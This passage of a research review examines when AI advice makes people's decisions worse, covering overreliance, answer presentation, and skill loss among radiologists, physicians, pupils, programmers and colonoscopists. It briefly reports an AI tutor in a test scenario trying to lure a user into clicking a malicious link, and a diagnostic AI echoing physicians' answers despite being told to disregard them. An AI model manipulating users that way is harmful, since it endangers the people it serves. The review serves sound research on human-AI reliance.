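Overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. At 80% overlap, the AI harms this person unless it has more than 0.6 × 20 = 12 clues. For an expert with 30 clues and the same background knowledge, the threshold rises to 24. Experts are therefore more at risk from a given AI at the same overlap, but a stronger AI can turn the loss into a gain.

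The person in this model gives the AI's evidence full weight. Real radiologists gave it much less weight, which would reduce both the harm from double counting and the benefit from new information.

### Gathering less information after advice

Advice can also worsen decisions because further checks no longer seem worth the effort. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) proves that this can happen even to a perfectly rational person whose AI is never wrong.

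In their example, a doctor decides whether to treat patients who may have a severe illness, a mild illness or a condition that makes the treatment dangerous. The doctor can run tests first, but more informative tests take more effort. The AI reveals only whether a patient has the severe illness. The last two columns show the share of each group that the doctor treats after choosing the tests that best balance information against effort.

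| Patient's condition | Share of patients | Value of treatment | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe illness | 10% | +3 | 86% | 100% |
| Mild illness | 30% | +1 | 44% | 0% |
| Treatment is dangerous | 60% | −3 | 1% | 0% |

Without the AI, the doctor tests everyone, and the tests detect many mild cases as well as most severe ones. With the AI, the doctor knows which cases are severe without testing. Treatment would endanger two thirds of the remaining patients and help the others only slightly, so the doctor stops testing and treats none of them. The average value of the decisions falls from 0.364 to 0.300 per patient. The doctor is still better off because the saved effort outweighs this loss, but patients with a mild illness are no longer treated.

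Chen and colleagues prove that this kind of harm is impossible when there are only two possibilities, such as disease and no disease, but it can occur when there are three or more. Advice replaces a person's starting belief with one of several new beliefs, each of which may lead them to do different checks. It does harm if the new beliefs lead, on average, to worse decisions than the starting belief would have. No AI can do this harm if a graph of decision quality against starting belief is convex, meaning it never bends downwards.

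This result is theoretical, and it's unclear how often such harm occurs in practice. Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment spent about 4% longer on each case with the AI, which doesn't suggest they put in less effort. But they couldn't order further tests, so the experiment couldn't detect the problem in the example.

### Discounting advice out of self-confidence

Overconfidence can make people reject advice that would have corrected them. This is consistent with the low weight the radiologists gave the AI's evidence, which was 0.53, about half the ideal, even after the researchers allowed for all the overlap with the radiologists' own evidence. General distrust of the AI probably wasn't the main reason, since only 16% of participants considered it inaccurate. But the model measures only how much weight people gave the advice, so it can't show that overconfidence was the cause.

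Suppose a radiologist thinks a condition is 20% likely, and the AI provides new evidence that should quadruple the odds. An ideal Bayesian would raise the estimate to 50%. A radiologist who gives full weight to their own view but a weight of 0.26 to the new evidence would raise it to only 26%. If they order a follow-up whenever the chance is above a third, they won't order one here, though the ideal Bayesian would. But they wouldn't have ordered it without the AI either, so the advice has done no harm.

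### Who accepts a chatbot's wrong answers?

People who trust AI more are more likely to accept its wrong answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

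In the first of three experiments, 359 people attempted seven puzzles. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. For each puzzle, the researchers randomly set the chatbot to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong.

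These figures include the nearly half of puzzles on which people chose not to consult the chatbot. When people did consult it, they accepted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. The results can't show how much scrutiny people applied, because someone can think hard about a puzzle and still find the wrong answer convincing.

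Across all three experiments, three traits predicted whether people who consulted the chatbot accepted its wrong answer or rejected it and solved the puzzle. The table shows how much the odds of accepting the wrong answer change for someone one standard deviation higher on each trait.

| Trait | Odds of accepting the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 4.4 times as high |
| Enjoyment of effortful thinking | 54% lower |
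| Reasoning ability | 63% lower |

Participants answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so their trust may be partly a result of relying on the chatbot. Reasoning ability may protect people because it helps them solve the puzzle themselves, in which case they don't need special skill at judging advice. In the second experiment, people with more trust in AI followed the chatbot more often overall, but people with higher reasoning ability didn't follow it detectably more or less often.

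AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study of 100 chest imaging cases. The researchers suggest that expertise may also protect readers of medical images from persuasive but wrong explanations. The study had only ten readers, so it is weak evidence about which readers are most at risk.

There is less evidence about AI literacy, meaning knowledge of how AI works and where it fails. The trial with trained physicians in Pakistan can't show whether this knowledge protects people, because the trial had no untrained group.

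A chatbot can also make people overconfident in the answers it helps them reach. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, although about half the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident, so they had little sense of when the chatbot had misled them.

### Time pressure, rewards and net harm

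Time pressure made people worse at the puzzles but didn't make them accept more of the chatbot's wrong answers. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people who consulted the chatbot accepted 72% of its wrong answers with a 30-second limit and 75% without one. With the limit, people who rejected a wrong answer were less likely to find the right one themselves.

In the third experiment, some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether their answer was right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among people without rewards or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of the chatbot's right answers, so they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

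These people didn't gain more from the chatbot. The chatbot was right about half the time in every condition below.

| Condition | Correct without the chatbot | Correct with access to it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 51.3% | +5.5 |
| Second, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% | +5.0 |
| Second, 30-second limit | 32.6% | 38.9% | +6.3 |
| Third, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% | +7.2 |
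| Third, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% | −0.9 |

People who received rewards and feedback accepted the fewest wrong answers but gained nothing from the chatbot overall. They solved more puzzles alone than the chatbot got right, so its advice could correct fewer of their answers and mislead them on more. This fits the gain formula in the previous section. However, the differences between conditions could be due to chance, because each person in the second and third experiments attempted only one puzzle without the chatbot.

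A trait that predicts accepting an AI's wrong answers doesn't necessarily predict net harm. Someone who is right 46% of the time without help will do better by copying every answer from an AI that is right 90% of the time, even though they also copy its mistakes.

Trusting AI more probably makes people gain more when it is right and lose more when it is wrong. Whether that trust helps overall depends on how often the AI is right compared with the user. Shaw and Nave measured how users' traits affected their accuracy when the chatbot was right and when it was wrong. But each person who had the chatbot solved at most one puzzle without it, so they couldn't identify which individuals the chatbot made worse.

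Different traits predict how much people gain from AI overall. Caplin and colleagues found that people who knew their ability was low gained the most. Martin similarly reports that lower skill and better calibration each predicted larger gains among the 68 radiologists who read the same X-rays with and without AI.

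## Does the way an answer is presented change who is harmed?

The way a system presents its answers can change who it harms. Most of the changes researchers have tested make people follow the AI more often without making them better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In the model of a single decision, this helps people who are less accurate than the AI and hurts people who are more accurate.

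Suppose again that an AI is right 80% of the time and that its errors are independent of the user's. The last two columns show how much the AI changes accuracy, in percentage points, for two people with different skill levels.

| Presentation | Right advice accepted in disagreements | Wrong advice accepted in disagreements | Person right 60% of the time alone | Person right 90% of the time alone |
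|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 50% | +10 | −5 |
| More persuasive | 70% | 70% | +14 | −7 |
| Less persuasive | 30% | 30% | +6 | −3 |
| Easier to judge | 60% | 20% | +17 | +1 |

A more persuasive presentation increases both the weaker user's gain and the stronger user's loss. Only a presentation that makes the advice easier to judge turns the stronger user's loss into a gain. To tell these two effects apart, an experiment has to measure how people respond to right and wrong advice separately. Measuring average accuracy isn't enough, because it also rises when people just follow an AI that is more accurate than they are.

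### Advice before or after the user's own judgment

The main trial with physicians doesn't show that it is safer to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested this with 70 US physicians, using a customised GPT-4 and the same six cases and scoring as the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's diagnoses before writing their own. The other 43 wrote their answers first, pasted them into the AI along with the case, and could revise them after reading its response.

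Physicians who saw the AI's response before answering scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the AI's response. The difference between the groups' final scores could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points), but on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's response first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

One possible reason is that the AI gave a less independent opinion once it had the physician's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, its output included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the AI did, even though it had been instructed to disregard the physician's answers. A second opinion that partly repeats the first adds little information, and the physician may mistake the repetition for confirmation. Designers could avoid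 this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the physician's answers.

After the AI's second opinion, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, usually by one point out of four. But the trial can't show which order better protects physicians when the AI is wrong, because it included no planted errors and the AI alone scored 87%, so early advice was usually good.

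Evidence from outside medicine shows more clearly that AI output has more influence when people see it early. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 people in the US to rate four products, such as a camera and a dog leash, after reading the seller's description. Participants then read an AI summary of customer reviews and a set of actual reviews, in either order, and rated the product again after each. The researchers made some summaries positive and others negative by reversing the judgments in Amazon's summaries.

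Ratings moved about 0.9 points on a five-point scale towards the AI summary when it came before the customer reviews, but only 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Negative summaries produced most of the difference, perhaps partly because the sellers' descriptions had already made people favourable, which left less room for a positive summary to raise ratings.

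Participants often underestimated the summaries' influence. They ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in 16% of cases, but it changed their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28%. These results don't show that the summaries made anyone's judgment worse, because the ratings had no right answer.

### Length and stated confidence

Longer explanations can make an AI seem more reliable than it is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely an LLM's answers were to be right. They overestimated the LLM's accuracy when they read its standard explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

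The same research also found that adjusting the explanations to reflect the model's confidence helped people distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Few other changes to presentation have improved people's judgment of the advice itself. However, these results describe people's beliefs about the answers, so they don't show whose decisions would improve.

A system can also display its confidence separately from the explanation. Qazi and colleagues' later trial, with 72 physicians, uses accuracy ratings with traffic-light signals. Such signals can improve people's judgment only if they are less reassuring when the AI is wrong.

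Suppose an AI is right on 80 cases in 100, and a light shows red on 10 of its 20 wrong answers and 8 of its 80 right ones, and green on the rest. The AI is then right about 88% of the time when the light is green and 44% of the time when it is red. Someone who is right 70% of the time alone could copy the green answers, use their own judgment on the red ones, and reach about 85% accuracy if their errors are independent of the AI's. But someone who is right 90% of the time alone would fall to about 88% by doing the same, so even an informative signal can harm an expert who accepts green answers without checking them.

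A model's confidence doesn't always indicate whether its answer is right. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-5-mini in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. Across a mix of tasks, the model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one about 81% of the time. On questions about whether an AI assistant was behaving deceptively, the figure was close to 50%, no better than chance. A traffic light based on the model's confidence would not help users decide which answers to trust on those questions.

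### Explanations and more detailed displays

Giving people more information about how an AI reached its answer can persuade them without helping them judge whether the answer is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, published in November 2026, describes an experiment with 240 people who had experience of buying or evaluating used cars. Each judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Everyone saw the AI's overall verdict. Some also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, and some saw written explanations.

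| What people saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict with explanation | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| All verdicts with explanations | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

People were most accurate with the fullest display because it led them to follow the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, and the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. A person who could judge these cars better than the AI might have done worse with the fullest display than with the simplest.

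Across all four displays, people overrode 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice. They had some ability to tell the two apart, but extra detail didn't improve it. They still overrode right advice more often in total (in 20.8% of all decisions, compared with 9.7% for wrong advice), because much more of the advice was right.

Showing the separate verdicts mainly changed people's decisions when the verdicts agreed with each other. For these cars, it raised how often people followed right advice from 71% to 80%, but cut how often they overrode wrong advice from 37.5% to 25%. Agreement was no reason to trust the AI more, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that its overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they could contain the same mistake.

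Showing the separate verdicts made almost no difference when they disagreed. People may not have known how to interpret the disagreement, and they never learned whether their answers were right. In a system where disagreement does predict errors, telling users so might help them more than showing both verdicts.

### Part of an answer

An AI can also offer partial help, such as a choice of answers, and leave more of the judgment to the user. Xu and colleagues tried two versions. In the first, people saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In the second, the model split each question into about nine smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, passed the rest to a person, and then combined all the answers into a final one.

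The researchers tested both methods on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. These included reading comprehension, logic puzzles, and spotting deceptive AI assistants.

| Method | Accuracy where the AI alone was right (46 questions) | Accuracy where the AI alone was wrong (76 questions) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without the study's AI help | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| Top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
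| Smaller questions | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

Showing two answers produced a significant gain only where the AI alone was right. A second option could also help people when the AI's first choice is wrong, but the researchers noticed that people tended to fix on the first option and discount the second. People adopted one of the AI's suggestions 61% of the time when its main answer was wrong and 77% of the time when it was right.

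Seeing two answers did not appear to harm people on average, even where the AI was wrong, but it probably did on some questions. For 15 of the 191 questions in the full low-confidence set, neither suggestion was right, and most people answered correctly without the suggestions but not with them. Because only a few people answered each question, some of these reversals could be chance. The comparison is also imperfect because people who weren't shown the suggestions could search the web and use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone.

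Splitting questions up didn't significantly change accuracy overall, but it failed badly on some tasks, including the questions about deceptive assistants, where every final answer was wrong. In one, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini broke the conversation into ten questions about topics like weeds and ground cover. None of them covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so a person who might have noticed the trick was left checking gardening advice.

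The method did better on factual questions that required several look-ups, where accuracy rose from 45% to 55%. But the test set had few questions of each kind, so this gain may be due to chance.

Highlighting is another form of partial help. Nielsen and colleagues gave law students legal complaints with AI-written summaries, with AI highlighting of important passages, with both, or with neither. Highlighting cut the time students needed by about 30% with no measurable loss of quality, while summaries changed neither speed nor quality. The combination also saved time, but less than highlighting alone.

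Highlighting may have worked better because students could read the original wording without having to check a summary against it. But it could also lead people to skip an important passage that the AI didn't mark, just as mammogram readers sometimes dismissed cancers that CAD hadn't marked. Average quality can't show whether this happened to some students.

### A warm tone and the decision to check

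A friendly tone may make people more likely to accept a chatbot's answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six factual questions, such as which non-primate animal was the first to recognise itself in a mirror. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question and was wrong half the time. Some participants saw neutral answers, while others saw the same information with emojis and friendly phrases, starting with "Amazing question!"

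The warm tone roughly doubled the odds that people would choose the chatbot's answer when it was wrong (p = 0.03). The estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, though not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance, but it seems to have made people agree with the chatbot more in general, with little sign that it made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

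The tone had no significant effect on accuracy, even when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had four options, so some people may have switched from one wrong answer to another, which would leave their accuracy unchanged. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a moderate loss of accuracy.

Participants could check the chatbot's answers, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Of the 199 people, 82 checked websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 never did. Checking was mostly a habit, and people were no more likely to check these sites when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

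People who trusted chatbots more checked fewer other sources. They were more accurate than others when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as would be expected if they simply followed it more often. People who knew more about AI and chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, but not detectably less accurate when it was right. This may mean they judged the advice better, although the researchers measured both trust and knowledge after the task.

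Checking ordinary websites didn't predict higher accuracy, possibly because the researchers looked for questions where online sources conflict or give partly correct answers. Using other AI tools did predict higher accuracy, but people chose when to use them, so the tools may not have caused it.

### Do different users react differently?

Most of these studies can't show whether a way of presenting answers protects one type of user and harms another. Steyvers, Nielsen and their colleagues mainly report averages across users, as do Wang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues.

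Some other studies measured relevant traits but didn't test whether those traits changed how presentation affected people. Everett and colleagues found that years of experience didn't significantly predict physicians' scores, which doesn't show whether seeing the AI's answer first suited junior or senior physicians better. In the used-car experiment, people who knew more about cars overrode more of the wrong advice, but they may have done so however the advice was displayed. Yazan and colleagues measured trust and knowledge of chatbots without testing whether a warm tone affected some people more than others.

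The best evidence that users react differently comes from *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, an experiment published in October 2026. In it, 455 people made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. The AI always advised one group but abstained from advising the other on two of the first six decisions. Both groups received the same kind of advice on the last two decisions, and the table shows how often they switched to the option the AI recommended.

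| Participants | AI always gave advice | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% by self-rated expertise | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between people with higher and lower self-rated expertise (p = 0.016), although the fall in the lower group could be chance. The researchers had planned this test before collecting the data. People's accuracy before seeing advice didn't predict how they reacted to abstention.

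Constant advice seems to have tired the self-rated experts. When their initial choice was poor, those who always received advice accepted 57% of the AI's suggestions early in the experiment and 41% later. Among those whose AI sometimes withheld advice, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%, and this group also found the tasks less mentally demanding.

All the advice in this experiment was correct, so accepting more of it couldn't make anyone's decisions worse. If the AI made mistakes, abstention could harm users who are more accurate than the AI, by keeping them receptive to advice they would do better to ignore. The researchers also withheld advice at random. A system that withheld its least reliable answers would protect users more directly, because they wouldn't see some of its wrong advice.

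*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three ways to make people think harder before accepting an AI's advice. In the experiment, 199 people replaced ingredients in meals to cut carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI. Some had to choose an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for the suggestion to appear, or click to request it. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most.

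Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. In Shaw and Nave's later experiments with a chatbot, such people were already less likely to accept wrong answers. Forcing users to think first may therefore be least helpful to the users most likely to be misled.

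## Who does worse once the assistance is taken away?

People who let a chatbot do a task for them tend to do worse on similar tasks afterwards than people who never had one. Randomised experiments with school pupils and programmers support this, though they measured learning within a single session. There is less evidence that AI makes experienced professionals lose a skill, and it comes mainly from one study of Polish doctors. A later Norwegian trial found no such loss.

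### Better work and less skill

AI can improve someone's work and still leave them less able to do it alone, because skill depends on practice and the AI takes over some of the practice. Retained skill is how well a person performs without AI after a period of using it. To find out whether AI has reduced that skill, researchers have to test AI users without AI and compare them with similar people who worked without it the whole time.

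Suppose two trainees are each right 60% of the time. One practises alone for six months and reaches 75%. The other practises with an AI and ends up right 80% of the time with it but still only 60% without it. Comparing their everyday work after six months would put the AI user five points ahead. Testing the AI user with and without the AI would give a treatment effect of +20 points. Neither study would compare the trainees when both work alone, where the AI user is now 15 points behind. If the AI user's accuracy without the AI had fallen to 55%, the treatment effect would look even better, at +25 points.

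*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that most data on AI use have this gap. Records of AI use at work cover huge numbers of people but reveal little about what they are learning. Controlled studies can measure learning, but only on a small scale. The paper doesn't conclude that AI is eroding skills across society, because neither kind of data can settle that.

### Polish doctors on days without AI

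In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

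| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Doctor found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and remained significantly lower after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Doctors using the AI found no more adenomas than they had before it arrived, although comparing only the last two rows would suggest that AI raised detection by about three points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials have overstated the benefits of AI because their control groups had become worse.

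The last row is also a reason to doubt that lost skill explains everything. In a separate trial, the same software raised detection by about a fifth, which would have lifted 28.4% to about 34%. Detection on AI days was well below that, so something probably lowered it on those days too. Doctors may have been searching less carefully with or without AI, or the patients may have had fewer adenomas.

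The patients changed after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the spare capacity to see people from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies of the kind in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Because these examinations replaced screening ones, doctors may not have been much busier, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. They also didn't know why 37% of the patients had come, so they could adjust only partly for the change in patients.

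van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, argue that doctors may simply redirect their attention when a tool takes over part of a task. In their view this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. In a published reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to find out whether the effect is real.

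### A Norwegian trial that found no loss

A larger trial with a different design found no significant change. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of at least 5 millimetres.

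| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a change between a fall of about five points and a rise of about two, so they don't rule out a moderate loss. The trial also didn't count smaller polyps, which doctors may be more likely to miss. For the inexperienced doctors, the rise from 31.9% to 36.3% disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between the doctors, because three with below-average starting rates performed few colonoscopies in the last phase. The group had gained well over a year of experience in the meantime, so they might have improved more without the AI.

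Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. Doctors who expect to have the software back soon may search less carefully on days without it. That would be a change of habit more than a loss of skill, but patients examined on those days would still be worse off.

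Little other research addresses this question in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence on deskilling only in the Polish study.

### School pupils who could ask for the answer

The best evidence that a tool's design affects learning comes from a Turkish high school. In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, randomly assigned about fifty maths classes, with nearly 1,000 pupils, to one of three ways of practising. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another also had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. The third had a version of the chatbot instructed to give hints and withhold the full answer. Each of the four sessions ended with an exam on similar problems, which pupils took without books or AI.

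| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score | Exam difference from textbooks only (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% | – |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% | −5.4 points (−9.7 to −1.1) |
| Hint-giving chatbot | 64.5% | 31.7% | −0.4 points (−2.9 to 2.2) |

Pupils who used the ordinary chatbot did much better during practice than pupils who used textbooks, but scored 17% lower in the exam. On average, they did not think they had learned less. Pupils who used the hint-giving version scored about the same in the exam as the textbook group, but believed they had done better.

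Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils copied the ordinary chatbot's work without engaging with it. Many had pasted in the question or asked for the answer. The chatbot was right only 51% of the time, but the results don't support the idea that it taught pupils wrong methods. When it tended to use a wrong method on a practice problem, pupils did much worse on that problem but not detectably worse on the matching exam problem. If pupils were copying, a newer model that makes fewer mistakes would raise practice scores without necessarily helping them learn.

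It is less certain that the hints protected the third group, because that version also had the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes that teachers had prepared for each problem. Copying seems to have mattered more than errors, so the refusal to give answers was probably important, but only an experiment that varied the refusal and the teachers' material separately could confirm this.

People can still learn when AI help includes the answers. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people. Those who received maths help written by ChatGPT, including worked solutions, improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for the comparison group. However, that group had no help at all, while the Turkish pupils without AI had their books and notes.

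### Programmers who handed over the work

Adults can also learn less when AI does the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library they had never used. Everyone could search the web, and half could also use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. Participants had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

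The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, with a plausible range of about 1 to 7 points, and didn't finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, so they got more practice at fixing them. Programmers who work with AI later also need to be able to find faults, so that they can check the code it writes.

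Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to fix and check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
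| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three groups averaged about 69%, close to the 67% Anthropic reports for programmers without AI, while the 12 in the first three averaged about 33%. People who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it.

These differences don't prove that asking for explanations protects learning, because people chose how to use the AI. A programmer who already understood similar libraries might ask only about concepts and score well anyway, while one who was lost might have the AI do the work. The groups are also very small. The Turkish experiment is better evidence that explanations help, since the researchers chose which chatbot each class received. The law trial in which early use of AI to understand the materials improved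 later unaided work also suggests that they do.

The quiz also came straight after the tasks, and the participants were paid a flat fee and told to work as fast as they could. Programmers who needed the library for their jobs might have tried harder to learn it. Nobody in this experiment lost a skill. The AI users learned less than they would have without the AI, but they probably still knew more about Trio than when they started.

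### Effort, and effects over months

A lower score after AI is taken away can reflect less effort as well as less skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes several experiments in which people solved problems with or without AI and then continued without it. In a reading comprehension experiment with 168 people, those who had used AI solved 76% of the last three problems, while the others solved 89%. The AI users also skipped more of these problems (8%). Skipping can account for at most eight points of the 13-point gap, so the AI users also gave more wrong answers.

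The losses may be larger over longer periods. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese pupils aged roughly 12 to 18 for 30 months. They compared the change in pupils' results after starting to use AI with the change among pupils who hadn't yet started. Homework scores rose by 18% and pupils finished their homework in 30% less time, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Scores in the high-school and college entrance exams fell by 18% and 24%, and the full loss took about two years to appear.

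According to *the 50 percent problem*, a commentary on the study, about 80% of the pupils started using AI and about half handed their homework over to it entirely. This resembles the copying in the Turkish classes, on a much larger scale. But the pupils chose when to start, and some may have turned to AI because they were losing interest in school, in which case their exam scores would have fallen somewhat anyway.

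### Do stronger or weaker people lose more?

None of these studies shows that prior ability predicts who loses skill. In the Turkish experiment, AI narrowed the gap between pupils during practice but not in the exam. Bastani and colleagues ran planned tests for differences between types of pupil and found "limited to no support" for any. The programmers with AI scored lower at every level of experience, but only four of the 52 had less than four years' experience, so the trial can't show whether beginners lose more.

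In Poland, detection fell most at the centre where it had been highest. That centre dropped 12.1 points from 39.7%, while one that started at 21.7% dropped less than one point. Budzyń and colleagues note that regression to the mean could explain the larger falls, and the differences between the four centres' falls are small enough to be due to chance. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors. Regression to the mean could also explain the women's larger fall, since they started higher, and this was one of many subgroup comparisons.

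Pedersen and colleagues describe a study by Okumura and colleagues that found the opposite of the pattern in the Polish centres. Over three years, doctors with high detection rates improved faster on colonoscopies without AI after the software arrived, while those with low rates showed no significant change. Doctors could also have improved for other reasons over that time.

Individual results are even harder to interpret. Pedersen and colleagues count six of their 13 doctors as worse in the last phase than in the first, five as better and two as unchanged. If a doctor performed 100 colonoscopies in each phase, the difference between the two rates would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer in the last phase.

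## Can a deployed system find the users it makes worse?

A deployed system could find some of the users it makes worse, but only if its operators collected information that workplaces rarely have. The system's records seldom show the right answer to a case and almost never show what the user would have decided alone.

The records do contain behaviour, such as how often someone accepts the AI's advice. But this is a poor guide to which users the AI makes worse, because following an AI closely makes some people better and others worse.

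### How many cases it takes to test one user

Suppose a user is right 75% of the time alone and 70% of the time with the AI. The simplest test gives them the AI on a random half of their cases and compares their accuracy on the two halves. The number of cases needed is:

**cases in each condition = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.05²**

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the loss. The answer is about 1,250 cases with the AI and as many without it. Larger losses are much easier to find:

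| Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the AI | Cases needed in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 73% | 7,500 |
| 75% | 70% | 1,250 |
| 75% | 65% | 325 |
| 75% | 55% | 85 |

Someone who makes 20 suitable decisions a day would need about six months to complete 2,500 cases. By then the developer may have replaced the model, and the user may have learned to work with it differently. The test is impractical when few cases are positive. If one scan in 100 shows cancer, detecting a five-point fall in a reader's sensitivity would take about 125,000 scans in each condition.

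Yu and colleagues advise measuring each radiologist's response to AI directly, since nothing else they tried predicted it well. On these figures, measuring this is realistic only when the loss is large or the decision is very common. Testing everyone would also wrongly flag about 25 of every 1,000 users whom the AI doesn't affect.

The 1,250 cases in each condition could instead come from 50 users with 25 each. This would test whether the AI harms a group on average, such as newly hired staff, without revealing which members it harms.

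### Asking users, and turning the AI off

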